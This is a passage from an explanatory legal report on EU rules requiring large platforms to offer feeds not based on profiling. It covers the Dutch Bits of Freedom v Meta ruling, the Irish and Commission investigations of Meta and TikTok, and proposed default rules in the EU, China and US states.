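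Reviglio and Fabbri say that platforms in Europe have adopted a "minimalist" reading of Article 27, under which they must make existing controls accessible but needn't create any. They argue that the DSA will fall short of its aims unless users can meaningfully shape what they see. That is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but Article 27's wording favours the platforms' reading, because the duty to provide a switch applies only "where several options are available".

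The minimalist reading makes less difference on the largest platforms. If their main feed uses profiling, Article 38 guarantees a second option, so Article 27 requires a direct and easy way to switch between the two. Article 38 explicitly adds its duty to those in Article 27.

Reviglio and Fabbri also want users to choose what percentage of their feed is personalised. The DSA doesn't require this either. A platform could voluntarily offer a slider for this, but the slider would satisfy Article 38 only if users could set it to zero.

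People must have access to a non-profiled feed "if they so wished", in the words of the EU General Court, but the law doesn't make it the default. Whether a platform must remember their choice is more contentious. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the digital rights group EDRi filed over YouTube, concedes that the law doesn't explicitly give users the right to make the non-profiled option their own default, but derives that right from Articles 25 and 27.

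Recital 67 partly supports this argument. Its examples of dark patterns include default settings that are very difficult to change and repeated requests to reconsider a choice the user has made. A profiled default is therefore lawful in itself, but a platform that keeps restoring it against the user's wishes may be breaking the law. The Dutch ruling against Meta also concerned how hard it was to find the non-profiled option and keep it on.

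### What counts as profiling?

Article 38 uses the data protection definition of profiling given earlier, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Nearly every feed is automated, and most use some personal data, so disputes are usually about what counts as evaluating a person.

Freshfields interprets the definition narrowly. On its reading, a non-profiled option mustn't use personal data to gain an insight about users that goes beyond the data they entered. The EU General Court used much stricter language, describing products selected "without any reliance on the collection of their personal data". Neither source discusses the four feeds below, so the table shows where their wording would lead:

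| Feed | Freshfields' reading | The court's wording, taken literally |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts, newest first | Allowed | Not allowed, because a list of followed accounts is personal data |
| Videos popular in the user's region | Allowed if the user entered the region, otherwise unclear | Doubtful |
| Results based only on the current video | Unclear | Doubtful if the platform links the viewing to the user |
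| Posts on topics the user ticked | Allowed | Not allowed if the platform stores the choices |

The first row is a good reason not to take the court's wording literally, because a literal reading would rule out the chronological feed of followed accounts, perhaps the most familiar way to avoid profiling. The judges were considering a shop and didn't need to decide this question to reject Amazon's case. Under the definition, a chronological feed is probably not profiling, because the user has chosen whom to follow and the system only sorts the posts by time. Ordering the same posts by the predicted chance of a reply is profiling, because the platform is predicting the user's behaviour.

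A chronological feed can still differ systematically between groups of people because, as Pershan and McCrosky point out, the accounts someone follows may reflect their ethnicity, for example. They are less worried about a feed based only on a rough location and a language setting, because such data reveal little else. The legal definition of profiling does mention location, but looking up the country in someone's account settings involves no prediction, whereas working out where they live from their movements would.

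Recommendations based on the current video are the hardest of the four cases to classify. The system uses what a person has just done to guess what they want next, which resembles predicting an interest. However, if everyone who opens the same video gets the same suggestions, there is a good argument for treating the feed as non-profiled, because the system is comparing videos rather than people. The argument fails once the system also considers the person's previous five videos, because two people watching the same clip would then get different suggestions based on their own past behaviour.

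If a user ticks "sport" and sees all sports posts in chronological order, the feed is personalised, but the platform has probably not profiled them, because they stated the interest and the system had nothing to infer. If the system then infers from their clicks that they prefer cycling to golf, it has started profiling them. A platform could likewise add a popularity or diversity slider to a non-profiled feed, as long as the feed used the slider's setting and not the user's behaviour.

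Platforms can't avoid profiling just by deleting sensitive information. Pershan and McCrosky illustrate this with an advertising system whose only information about each person is the length of their hair. If short-haired people click on an advert more often, the system learns to show it mainly to them. Because most of them are men, the system then treats men and women differently without any record of gender. Real platforms have much richer data, so they can make such inferences about almost any characteristic. Removing "gender" or "politics" from the data behind an engagement-ranked feed therefore doesn't make it non-profiled, because the system still predicts what each person will do.

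It is also unclear whether Article 38 stops a platform from profiling users while they have the non-profiled option on. The article concerns what the option is based on, so a company might argue that it can keep updating a user's profile as long as the feed doesn't use it. The EU's privacy regulators believe that profiling should stop while the option is on.

### How platforms have set up the option

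TikTok and Meta announced their non-profiled options in August 2023, in statements that Pershan and McCrosky quote at length. The table combines these with X's help pages, described earlier, and with EDRi's observations of LinkedIn and YouTube from February 2026:

| Platform | What users see without profiling | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Popular local and worldwide videos in the For You and LIVE feeds; Following and Friends in order of time; search results popular in their region and language | Recommendations that match their interests |
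| Facebook and Instagram | Reels and Stories from followed accounts, newest first; search results based only on the words they enter | Reels and Stories from accounts they don't follow |
| X | Posts from followed accounts, newest first; topics popular in a chosen place | Suggested posts by strangers |
| LinkedIn | A feed with the most recent posts first | A feed with the "most relevant" posts first |
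| YouTube | Suggestions next to the video they are watching | Their viewing history and all recommendations on the home page, according to EDRi |

The differences follow from what each company replaced profiling with. On TikTok's non-profiled feed, users can still discover strangers' videos, but only popular ones. People who choose Meta's option see what their friends and favourite accounts post, whether or not it is popular, but they may have little to watch if those accounts rarely make Reels. Pershan and McCrosky suggest that Meta's version may be more pleasant to use, because following people matters more on Facebook and Instagram than on TikTok. Reviglio and Fabbri doubt that a completely non-personalised feed is much use on any of the three platforms.

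Several of these options cover search as well as the feed, because the law applies to each recommender system separately. According to Freshfields, the law's definition of a recommender system includes any automated system that a platform uses to suggest content or determine its order or prominence, including in response to a search. A company that offers a chronological main feed but still profiles people in its video tab has done only part of what Article 38 requires.

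The names of feed options can also mislead users. X's Following tab is reportedly no longer chronological by default, so opening it doesn't automatically turn profiling off. Facebook called its non-profiled version "Feeds" and, according to EDRi, didn't explain what that meant. LinkedIn's choice between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first" is easier to understand, and EDRi presents it as a model because it appears at the top of the feed.

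Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. Auditors don't always apply the same standard. KPMG and EY, for example, reached opposite verdicts on fairly similar user controls.

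### YouTube's empty home page

EDRi tested YouTube's website and apps in February 2026 and complained to Belgium's telecoms regulator the following month. It alleges that users can get non-profiled recommendations only by turning off YouTube History, which lets people find videos they have already watched. Users also lose the viewing record in their Google account. EDRi argues that this bundling is technically unnecessary, since YouTube could keep the list for users without using it for recommendations.

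Turning off YouTube's History takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. According to EDRi, none of these steps mentions that a non-profiled option exists, so people have to know about it already. YouTube warns users that the change may limit personalised features across Google's services, and describes History as "paused" instead of off.

Users who complete the process see a home page with no videos and a prominent prompt to turn History back on, which takes two clicks. Recommendations still appear next to a playing video. EDRi presumes that these don't use profiling, though it couldn't see how YouTube selects them.

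These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, the argument under Article 27 looks strong. The article requires the switch to be directly and easily accessible from the place where YouTube ranks its videos. A setting that is several menus away and has a name that doesn't mention recommendations would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Whether an empty home page complies with Article 38 depends on how one reads the article. EDRi says that the home page has its own recommender system and therefore needs its own non-profiled option. Google could reply that a page without recommendations doesn't profile anyone. The EU General Court's description of Article 38 favours EDRi, because it refers to people "being offered" products chosen without their data, which implies they should have something to choose from. But the court wasn't asked whether an empty page would be enough.

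EDRi also says that the warnings, the hidden setting and the permanent prompt are dark patterns. Google may have a better defence here, because Article 25, unlike Article 27, doesn't apply to practices already covered by data protection law or the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices. A setting that controls whether Google stores someone's viewing history is arguably a data protection matter.

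EDRi wants YouTube to put a switch beside the search bar, separate it from History, remember the user's choice across devices and remove the prompt. For the home page, it suggests showing popular videos or the videos other users have watched most in the past hour, day or week. Either would fill the page without profiling anyone, but would also direct people to videos that are already successful. EDRi's other model, the open-source video platform PeerTube, lets people choose between trending, most liked and recently added videos. Only the recently added option shows new videos before anyone has watched them.

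## How have courts and regulators enforced the duty?

The clearest enforcement so far came from a lawsuit in the Netherlands, where a court ordered Meta to make its non-profiled feeds easier to find and keep switched on. Ireland's regulator is investigating the same problem but has not yet reached a decision. The European Commission has mostly relied on the DSA's risk rules, which let it challenge the profiled feed itself.

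### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Meta has offered chronological feeds of followed accounts on Facebook and Instagram since 2023. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected that these feeds were hard to find and impossible to keep on.

Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF examined Meta's apps in February 2024, July 2024 and March 2025. In their *Complaint against Meta Platforms*, they reported that users needed extra steps to reach the chronological feed on every visit. The only change they noticed between the last two checks was that Facebook had moved its "Feeds" box from the bottom of a menu page to the top.

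Bits of Freedom asked Meta to respect users' choices, and Meta refused. After talks failed, the group sued in Amsterdam in September 2025. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure that leads to a provisional ruling, because the Netherlands was due to elect a parliament on 29 October. Fabbri lists four complaints:

- The non-profiled option wasn't directly and easily accessible.
- The apps returned to the profiled feed at the start of each session and when users moved between sections.
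- Users had no way to make a lasting choice.
- Switching to the non-profiled feed removed essential functions from the interface.

On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court held that selecting a non-profiled feed is an active choice, which users don't reverse just by opening another part of the app. Article 27 of the DSA entitles users to select and change their preferred ranking option. In the court's view, a platform doesn't respect that right if users have to select the same option again each time they open the app, as Instagram users had to do for the chronological feed.

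The court also found that these repeated requests cause "choice fatigue" and undermine users' autonomy. It therefore treated the resets as a dark pattern under Article 25 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). This interpretation was important because the DSA doesn't explicitly require platforms to remember a user's choice of feed. But the ruling leaves the profiled feed as the default for users who haven't chosen another.

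The court gave Meta two weeks to make Facebook and Instagram keep a Dutch user's choice of feed when the user moved to another section or closed and reopened the app. Within the same period, Meta had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible to Dutch users on Facebook's home page, in the Reels sections of both platforms, and on the home page of Instagram's Android app. The court used the platforms' own comments sections as its model, where users could click "For you" or "Latest".

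For each day that it failed to comply fully, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to a total of €5 million.

### The postponement and the appeal

Meta told the court that the changes would take six to twelve months, and that any order should apply only until the election. Fabbri considers these arguments inconsistent and concludes that Meta didn't intend to comply. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a legal defence, since lawyers often make alternative arguments in case one fails. But if the court had accepted both, the order would have expired before Meta had to change anything.

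On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended the orders until 31 December. The Dutch therefore voted without the changes, although the election was one of the main reasons for the urgency.

Meta said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026). That was 96 days after the ruling, about half the minimum time Meta had said it needed. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March because of technical problems. Bits of Freedom acknowledges in *Meta implements and appeals court orders* that Meta had made most of the required changes. Dutch users can now choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first, and the apps remember that choice.

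Shortly before the appeal hearing on 26 January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that Facebook and Instagram had broken the DSA. Meta still disagreed with the finding but said it would contest it in full proceedings. Its remaining objections concerned the urgency of the case and the two-week deadline.

The appeal court therefore didn't examine whether resetting a user's feed breaks the law. EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) suggests otherwise, quoting the judgment as confirming Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct". But in the English version published by Bits of Freedom, that passage describes what the lawsuit aimed to stop, and the judges call the conduct "(alleged)".

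The appeal court upheld both orders on 10 March 2026. The judges considered the case urgent even after the election because it concerned users' freedom to gather information. They gave little weight to Meta's wish for more time, since even 4% of users is a large number of people.

Bits of Freedom lost on two points. It argued that some Instagram users wouldn't realise that a small "v" next to "For You" opened a menu with the non-profiled feed. The judges thought people would recognise this as a common symbol for a drop-down menu. They also declined to consider the functions that Instagram and Facebook remove when someone switches to that feed, because the group hadn't asked for an order about them. A platform might therefore satisfy both orders with a feed that is easy to keep on but unpleasant to use.

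The judges raised the limit on penalty payments from €5 million to €10 million because they thought the lower limit gave a company of Meta's size too little reason to comply. They refused the group's request for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days, compared with 50 under the old one. The €10 million is a maximum, and the judgment didn't order Meta to pay any of it.

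In May 2026, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how lower courts applied the law but doesn't reassess the facts. The case was still pending at the end of July. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins, Dutch users could again have the same feeds as the rest of the EU, while a win for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent.

The second prediction may be optimistic. Because Meta dropped its main objections before the appeal judgment, the Supreme Court may never need to decide what the DSA requires. A ruling on that question is more likely to come from the full proceedings Meta has announced.

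### Who should decide?

Meta maintains that the Commission and other European regulators should handle the dispute, not national courts. Fabbri replies that private lawsuits are one way to enforce the DSA, alongside action by regulators.

The Dutch orders apply only in the Netherlands, and Meta changed its apps only for users there. Dutch users can now keep a chronological Instagram feed on, while users in Belgium have to keep selecting it. Meta does have a practical point, because if courts in several countries ordered different designs, it might have to maintain several versions of each app. But it could avoid much of this by giving all EU users the Dutch version.

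Waiting for regulators would also have taken much longer. Bits of Freedom and its partners complained to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in April 2025, five months before the lawsuit. The regulator took about a year to open an investigation, while the Amsterdam court ruled within about a month of the suit being filed.

### Complaints to national regulators

The four groups filed their complaint on behalf of an Irish user of Facebook and Instagram. They went to the Irish regulator because Meta's EU company is in Ireland. EDRi later made much the same legal argument about YouTube.

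Coimisiún na Meán opened separate investigations into Facebook and Instagram on 5 May 2026. According to its *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), the regulator will examine whether users can easily select and change their preferred feed (Article 27) and whether the apps manipulate them away from choosing a feed that isn't based on profiling (Article 25).

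The investigations don't rely on Article 38, probably because the DSA lets only the Commission enforce the extra duties of the largest platforms. This may make little difference here, because nobody disputes that Meta offers a non-profiled feed, and Article 27 covers the control for switching to it.

Meta denied breaking the law and noted that it had announced a non-profiled option in 2023, according to the Irish Examiner's *Coimisiún na Meán launches investigations into Meta over ‘dark patterns’*. The announcement doesn't answer the main complaint, that people struggle to find the option and keep it on.

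The possible penalty is far larger than in the Dutch case. The regulator can fine a company up to 6% of its annual turnover, which for Meta could be up to $12 billion per violation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Ireland moves deeper into DSA oversight with new Meta dark patterns probe*.

Meta asked the Irish High Court in July to halt both investigations. Western People's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* reports that Meta's case rests partly on its claim that only its Irish subsidiary provides Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The regulator is investigating the American parent company, Meta Platforms Inc. Which company counts as the provider could affect the size of a fine, because the maximum depends on the provider's turnover.

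Elon Musk and X's parent company had made a similar argument against an investigation into how X handles appeals over reported content. The High Court rejected their challenge in November 2026. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, the judge let the investigation continue and noted that Musk and the company could raise the same issues again if the outcome was unfavorable to them.

The judge also called the ruling a "form of lead judgment" that would allow shorter judgments in other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026). It isn't clear whether Meta's challenge is one of those cases. The ruling doesn't decide Meta's case, but it makes the Facebook and Instagram investigations less likely to end early.

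EDRi filed the YouTube complaint in Belgium in March 2026. Google's EU company is in Ireland, so the Belgian regulator can pass the complaint to its Irish counterpart. Neither regulator appears to have announced an investigation in response. If this complaint takes as long as the one about Meta, an investigation would begin in spring 2027.

EDRi and its partners welcomed the Meta investigations but criticised how little the Irish regulator told them while it assessed their complaint. They also argue that enforcement depends heavily on outsiders. In this case, campaign groups documented the design, filed the complaint and won the first court order.

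### What the Commission has done

The Commission began by requesting information from companies, without accusing them of breaking the law. In July 2024 it asked Amazon how its recommender systems worked and how customers could opt out of profiling. In October 2024 it asked YouTube and Snapchat which criteria their recommenders used and how the systems might amplify risks to elections, mental health and children. It also asked TikTok how the company prevented manipulation and reduced risks to elections.

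In its August 2025 research tender, the Commission sought models of how people and recommender systems influence each other. It wanted to know how often users switch to a non-profiled feed, give explicit feedback or change other settings. By then, the first very large platforms had been required to offer a non-profiled option for two years. Fabbri takes the tender as a sign that the Commission is still building the technical knowledge it needs.

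The Commission has invoked that duty against online shops. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission opened proceedings against the clothing retailer Shein on 17 February 2026. Besides illegal products and addictive design, the proceedings cover whether Shein explains its main ranking criteria and offers a recommender option without profiling. The Commission had included the same two duties in its October 2024 proceedings against Temu, another online shop. Opening proceedings means that the Commission suspects a breach but has not established one.

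No social media platform appears to have faced a Commission finding under Article 38. The main actions on recommender systems rest on different parts of the law:

| Action | Company | Articles | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam ruling, October 2025 | Meta | 25, 27, 38 | Feed choices that reset or are hard to find | Upheld on appeal; Meta has gone to the Supreme Court |
| Commission, February 2026 | TikTok | 34, 35 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
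| Commission, February 2026 | Shein | 27, 38 and others | Ranking criteria and the non-profiled option | Proceedings opened |
| Irish regulator, May 2026 | Meta | 25, 27 | Feed choices that are hard to find or manipulated | Investigations opened; Meta has challenged them in court |
| Commission, July 2026 | Meta | 34, 35 | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| Commission, November 2026 | TikTok | 34, 35 | Repeated recommendation of similar, potentially harmful videos | Preliminary finding |

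The Commission has already fined X for a dark pattern, though not one involving feeds. The €120 million fine, issued in December 2025, covered several breaches, including a misleading blue tick that users could buy without a meaningful identity check. Pingen describes this as the first decision that a company had broken the DSA. A separate investigation into X's recommender systems, which began in December 2023, continues.

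### Why the findings concern risk

The Commission based its three preliminary findings on recommenders on Articles 34 and 35, the DSA's rules on systemic risks.

The first, on 6 February 2026, concerned features that keep people on TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It preliminarily finds that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental health.

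The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), which advises members of the European Parliament, says that small adjustments or optional user controls might not be enough. TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*.

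In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. It said features such as highly personalised recommendations encourage people to keep scrolling on "autopilot". A separate investigation continues into whether the two platforms draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar content, according to *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, by the law firm Slaughter and May.

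Articles 34 and 35 let the Commission demand changes to the default feed, but cases under them are harder to prove than cases about whether an app saves a setting. In a case about a setting, a judge mainly needs to know what happens when a user closes and reopens the app. To show that a recommender creates a serious risk, the Commission needs evidence about what people see, how it affects them and whether the platform's precautions work, and the company can dispute each point.

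American pressure on the EU over its digital laws may also have contributed to the lack of guidance on user controls, but Fabbri doubts that it is the full explanation, because the EU has imposed large fines on Apple and Meta under its Digital Markets Act. In July 2026, Fabbri suggested that the Commission might avoid describing a compliant feed because companies could easily attack the technical details. Four months later, however, the Commission proposed specific changes to TikTok's feed.

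### The November finding against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't dealt adequately with rabbit holes. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the For You feed recommends. If a person repeatedly watches weight-loss videos, for example, the system treats this as interest and shows more of them, even if the person finds them upsetting.

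Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including clips from the "what I eat in a day" trend. Officials argued that watching hundreds of such videos in a row can harm a young or vulnerable person, even if a single one may be harmless.

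Officials described the case as the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. The February finding had mentioned TikTok's recommender, but along with notifications and endless scrolling.

The Commission criticised both TikTok's automatic precautions and the tools it gives users. It found that "dispersion", TikTok's term for breaking up runs of similar videos, didn't reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "Not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission says this is because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less.

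Independent tests partly support this. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, the button sharply reduced cooking videos, but in some of the longer tests a rejected topic became more common again once an account resumed watching it. Those tests covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, not sadness or body image. The Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outside researchers can't check how quickly the button stopped working.

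TikTok's published risk assessment gives further reason for doubt. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined the 2025 report, in which the company rates the risks of online engagement as medium-high before precautions and medium afterwards. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion, however, deals with videos that TikTok allows, so the removals can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth permitted video about dieting.

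Isola notes that TikTok similarly measures its user tools by how many people adopt them rather than by their effects. Adoption figures don't show whether people who set up filters saw much less of the content they rejected.

### Explicit preferences instead of viewing time

The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), it gave four examples of suitable changes:

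- rely more on users' explicit preferences
- stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations
- make user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

Suppose someone has pressed "Not interested" on three diet videos but still watches each new one to the end. If the system gives viewing time more weight than the refusals, it will treat diet videos as something the person wants. Under the Commission's proposal, it would use the three refusals instead of the viewing time. Narayanan objected to passive signals on Twitter for a similar reason.

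The proposal wouldn't prevent every rabbit hole, because it targets viewing time, while the Commission's description of the problem also includes likes. Someone who likes one weight-loss video after another could still end up with a feed full of them.

Many users also rarely press any buttons, so without viewing time TikTok would know little about what they want. It could ask them to choose topics, or show them more videos that are popular with everyone, which would increase popularity bias. The redesigned feed would probably still involve profiling, because TikTok could keep predicting people's interests from their likes and other actions. It would therefore differ from the non-profiled feed that Article 38 requires and TikTok already offers.

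TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, it also said that the Commission had distorted how the platform works, and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". Figures on how often topics that users reject return to their feeds would be a stronger reply, because the dispute is about whether the controls work.

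TikTok can now inspect the Commission's evidence and respond in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, its advisory group on the DSA. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites an estimate of more than €30 billion for TikTok's 2025 turnover, so the maximum fine would be more than €1.8 billion.

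Other companies may face similar demands. Officials told reporters that other platforms also draw people into rabbit holes and that the Commission was looking beyond TikTok. They also said the investigation had inspired part of a proposed EU law on how platforms recommend content to children.

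## Should the feed without profiling be the default?

On the largest social platforms, people who never open the settings get a profiled feed. A law could instead make profiling opt-in, or require every user to choose. Neither of the EU's two proposals from autumn 2026 would give all users a non-profiled feed by default. One would limit how platforms personalise feeds for minors, and those limits could also affect adults who haven't proved their age.

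### How much difference does a default make?

Under an opt-out rule, people start with the profiled feed and can leave it. Under an opt-in rule, they start with a non-profiled feed and can ask for profiling. With a forced choice, they have to pick a feed before they see one.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) tested the same three arrangements for organ donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine having just moved to a new state. Where the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors. Where the default was to donate, 82% stayed donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate, so most of the people in the first group who didn't sign up probably had no objection to donating.

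Those answers were hypothetical, but real decisions follow a similar pattern. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines an American company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its savings plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to ask to join.

A default is weaker when a company wants people to opt out of it. In 2010, American regulators barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit card purchases unless the customer had opted in. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks persuaded many customers to opt in, especially those who overdrew most often. A platform that earns more from profiled feeds would have a similar motive, and it designs the screen where people choose their feed.

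YouGov's American poll, in which 46% preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one, gives a rough idea of what each rule might do. Suppose that half of the people who dislike their default change it, and that the undecided 28% split evenly when they have to choose:

| Rule | People with a chronological feed | People with a feed they don't want |
|---|---|---|
| Profiled feed by default | 23% | 23% |
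| Chronological feed by default | 87% | 13% |
| Forced choice | 60% | 0% |

Changing the default moves 64% of people to another feed, including 13% who preferred the old one. Among the heaviest users, who leaned towards algorithmic feeds, a chronological default would leave slightly more people with the wrong feed than a profiled default (22% versus 19%). The forced choice does best in this example partly because people are assumed to know which feed they will like.

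### Minors' feeds under the KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It can't become law unless the European Parliament and the member states agree (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

Its main rule on feeds is Article 10. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, a recommender system for minors would have to:

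- give the most weight to preferences that users state explicitly
- switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behaviour
- avoid using personal data from outside the service
- avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, including through repetition

A 16-year-old could tick "football" and "chemistry" and get posts about both, but the platform couldn't by default recommend videos based on how long the teenager had watched earlier ones. Like the redesign the Commission later asked of TikTok, this isn't a ban on profiling.

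Profiling matters more directly in Article 6, which would stop people under 15 from opening their own accounts on risky services. A service counts as risky if it meets any of five criteria: it uses a profiling-based recommender, offers livestreaming to an open audience, allows contact with strangers, recommends content or contacts from outside a user's existing connections, or has features that encourage long or repeated use. A platform that meets any of the other four criteria therefore couldn't admit 14-year-olds just by turning profiling off. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, a German legal overview by Dreyer, concludes that every platform with a large audience today meets at least one of the five.

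Parents could set up restricted accounts, limited to an hour a day, for children aged 13 and 14. Children under 13 could use only video services designed for them, through a parent's account and with all recommendations off. Theirs would therefore be the only feed certain to be non-profiled.

The proposal could affect adults because its design duties apply unless the provider has established that a user is over 18, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* Until the provider has done so, an adult would get the same protections as a teenager. Dreyer notes that the general design duties also cover people who watch without an account, as on YouTube. For many adults, the proposal could work like an opt-in rule that requires an age check for full personalisation.

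In *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) objects that the law would spread intrusive age checks and reduce everyone's privacy. This objection is strong against rules that depend on age. It is much weaker against a non-profiled default that applies to everyone and that any user can change, because the platform wouldn't need to know who is a child.

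### What Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers

The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law reform that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. If adopted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

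The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) limits the new rules on addictive design to commercial practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Keeping someone on a free app can therefore be a commercial practice even if they never buy anything.

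Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app on consecutive days, and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to give users a way to switch these features off.

Article 17 doesn't appear to require a switch for personalised ranking. The features on that list affect how a platform delivers the posts that ranking has selected. Someone who turned off uninterrupted scrolling might have to press a button after every twenty posts, but could still see the same posts in the same order.

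In 2025 the Commission was considering a plan that went further, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It would have switched addictive features off by default and let users opt out of algorithm-driven recommendations. A general opt-out would have mattered most on platforms with fewer than 45 million EU users, because the DSA does not require them to offer a feed without profiling. The wording may still change, and Sibony and colleagues note that Article 17 allows the Commission to make updates later. Regulators might also argue that a highly personalised recommender is itself addictive, as the Commission has in its cases against TikTok and Meta.

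The Commission also considered requiring companies to switch attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly because it was concerned about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. But in the same assessment, the Commission counts the value of lost time among the harms to consumers and estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year. If some of the time people spend on an app is a loss to them, then part of the disruption to business is the law's intended benefit.

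Other parts of the proposal could help people keep a non-profiled feed on. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 10 would ban manipulative design by any trader with an online interface, without the DSA's exemption for practices that other laws cover. A blacklist would also prohibit repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

### Rules outside the EU

China has had an opt-out rule since March 2022. Companies that recommend content must offer an option that isn't based on users' personal characteristics, or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. The rule applies to companies of any size, unlike the DSA's duty, but they can still make the profiled feed the default.

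New York and California have reversed the default for minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, prohibit personalised "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent consents. The New York law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the law's rules on feeds. The judges reasoned that whether an algorithm expresses a platform's own views depends on how it works, so NetChoice couldn't settle the question for all its members at once. Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own lawsuits two months later.

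California went further on 10 September 2026 with Assembly Bill 1709, which bans addictive feeds and autoplay for people under 16, even with parental consent. The law covers feeds that select or prioritise posts using any information associated with the user or the user's device (Rijo, 2026, *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*). That is broader than the EU's definition of profiling, because the platform needn't evaluate or predict anything. Posts that a user has explicitly requested are exempt, which probably protects a chronological feed of followed accounts. A list of videos popular near the user seems harder to defend, because it relies on the device's location.

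The age checks under Assembly Bill 1709 depend on another California law that had not yet taken effect when the governor signed it. The table compares the starting point under each rule:

| Rule | People covered | Starting point | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | EU users of the largest platforms | Profiled feed allowed | The user | In force |
| China's 2022 rules | Users of recommendation services | Profiled feed allowed | The user | In force |
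| KIDS Act, Article 10 | Minors, and anyone whose age the platform hasn't established | No recommendations from implicit signals | Adults, by showing their age | Proposal |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Consumers in the EU | Autoplay and similar features allowed | The user | Proposal |
| New York, 2024 | Under 18 | No personalised feed | A parent | Takes effect 180 days after final rules |
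| California, 2024 | Under 18 | No personalised feed | A parent | Appeals court declined to block the feed rules in September 2025 |
| California, 2026 | Under 16 | No personalised feed | Nobody | Signed in September 2026 |

### Do off switches leave the work to users?

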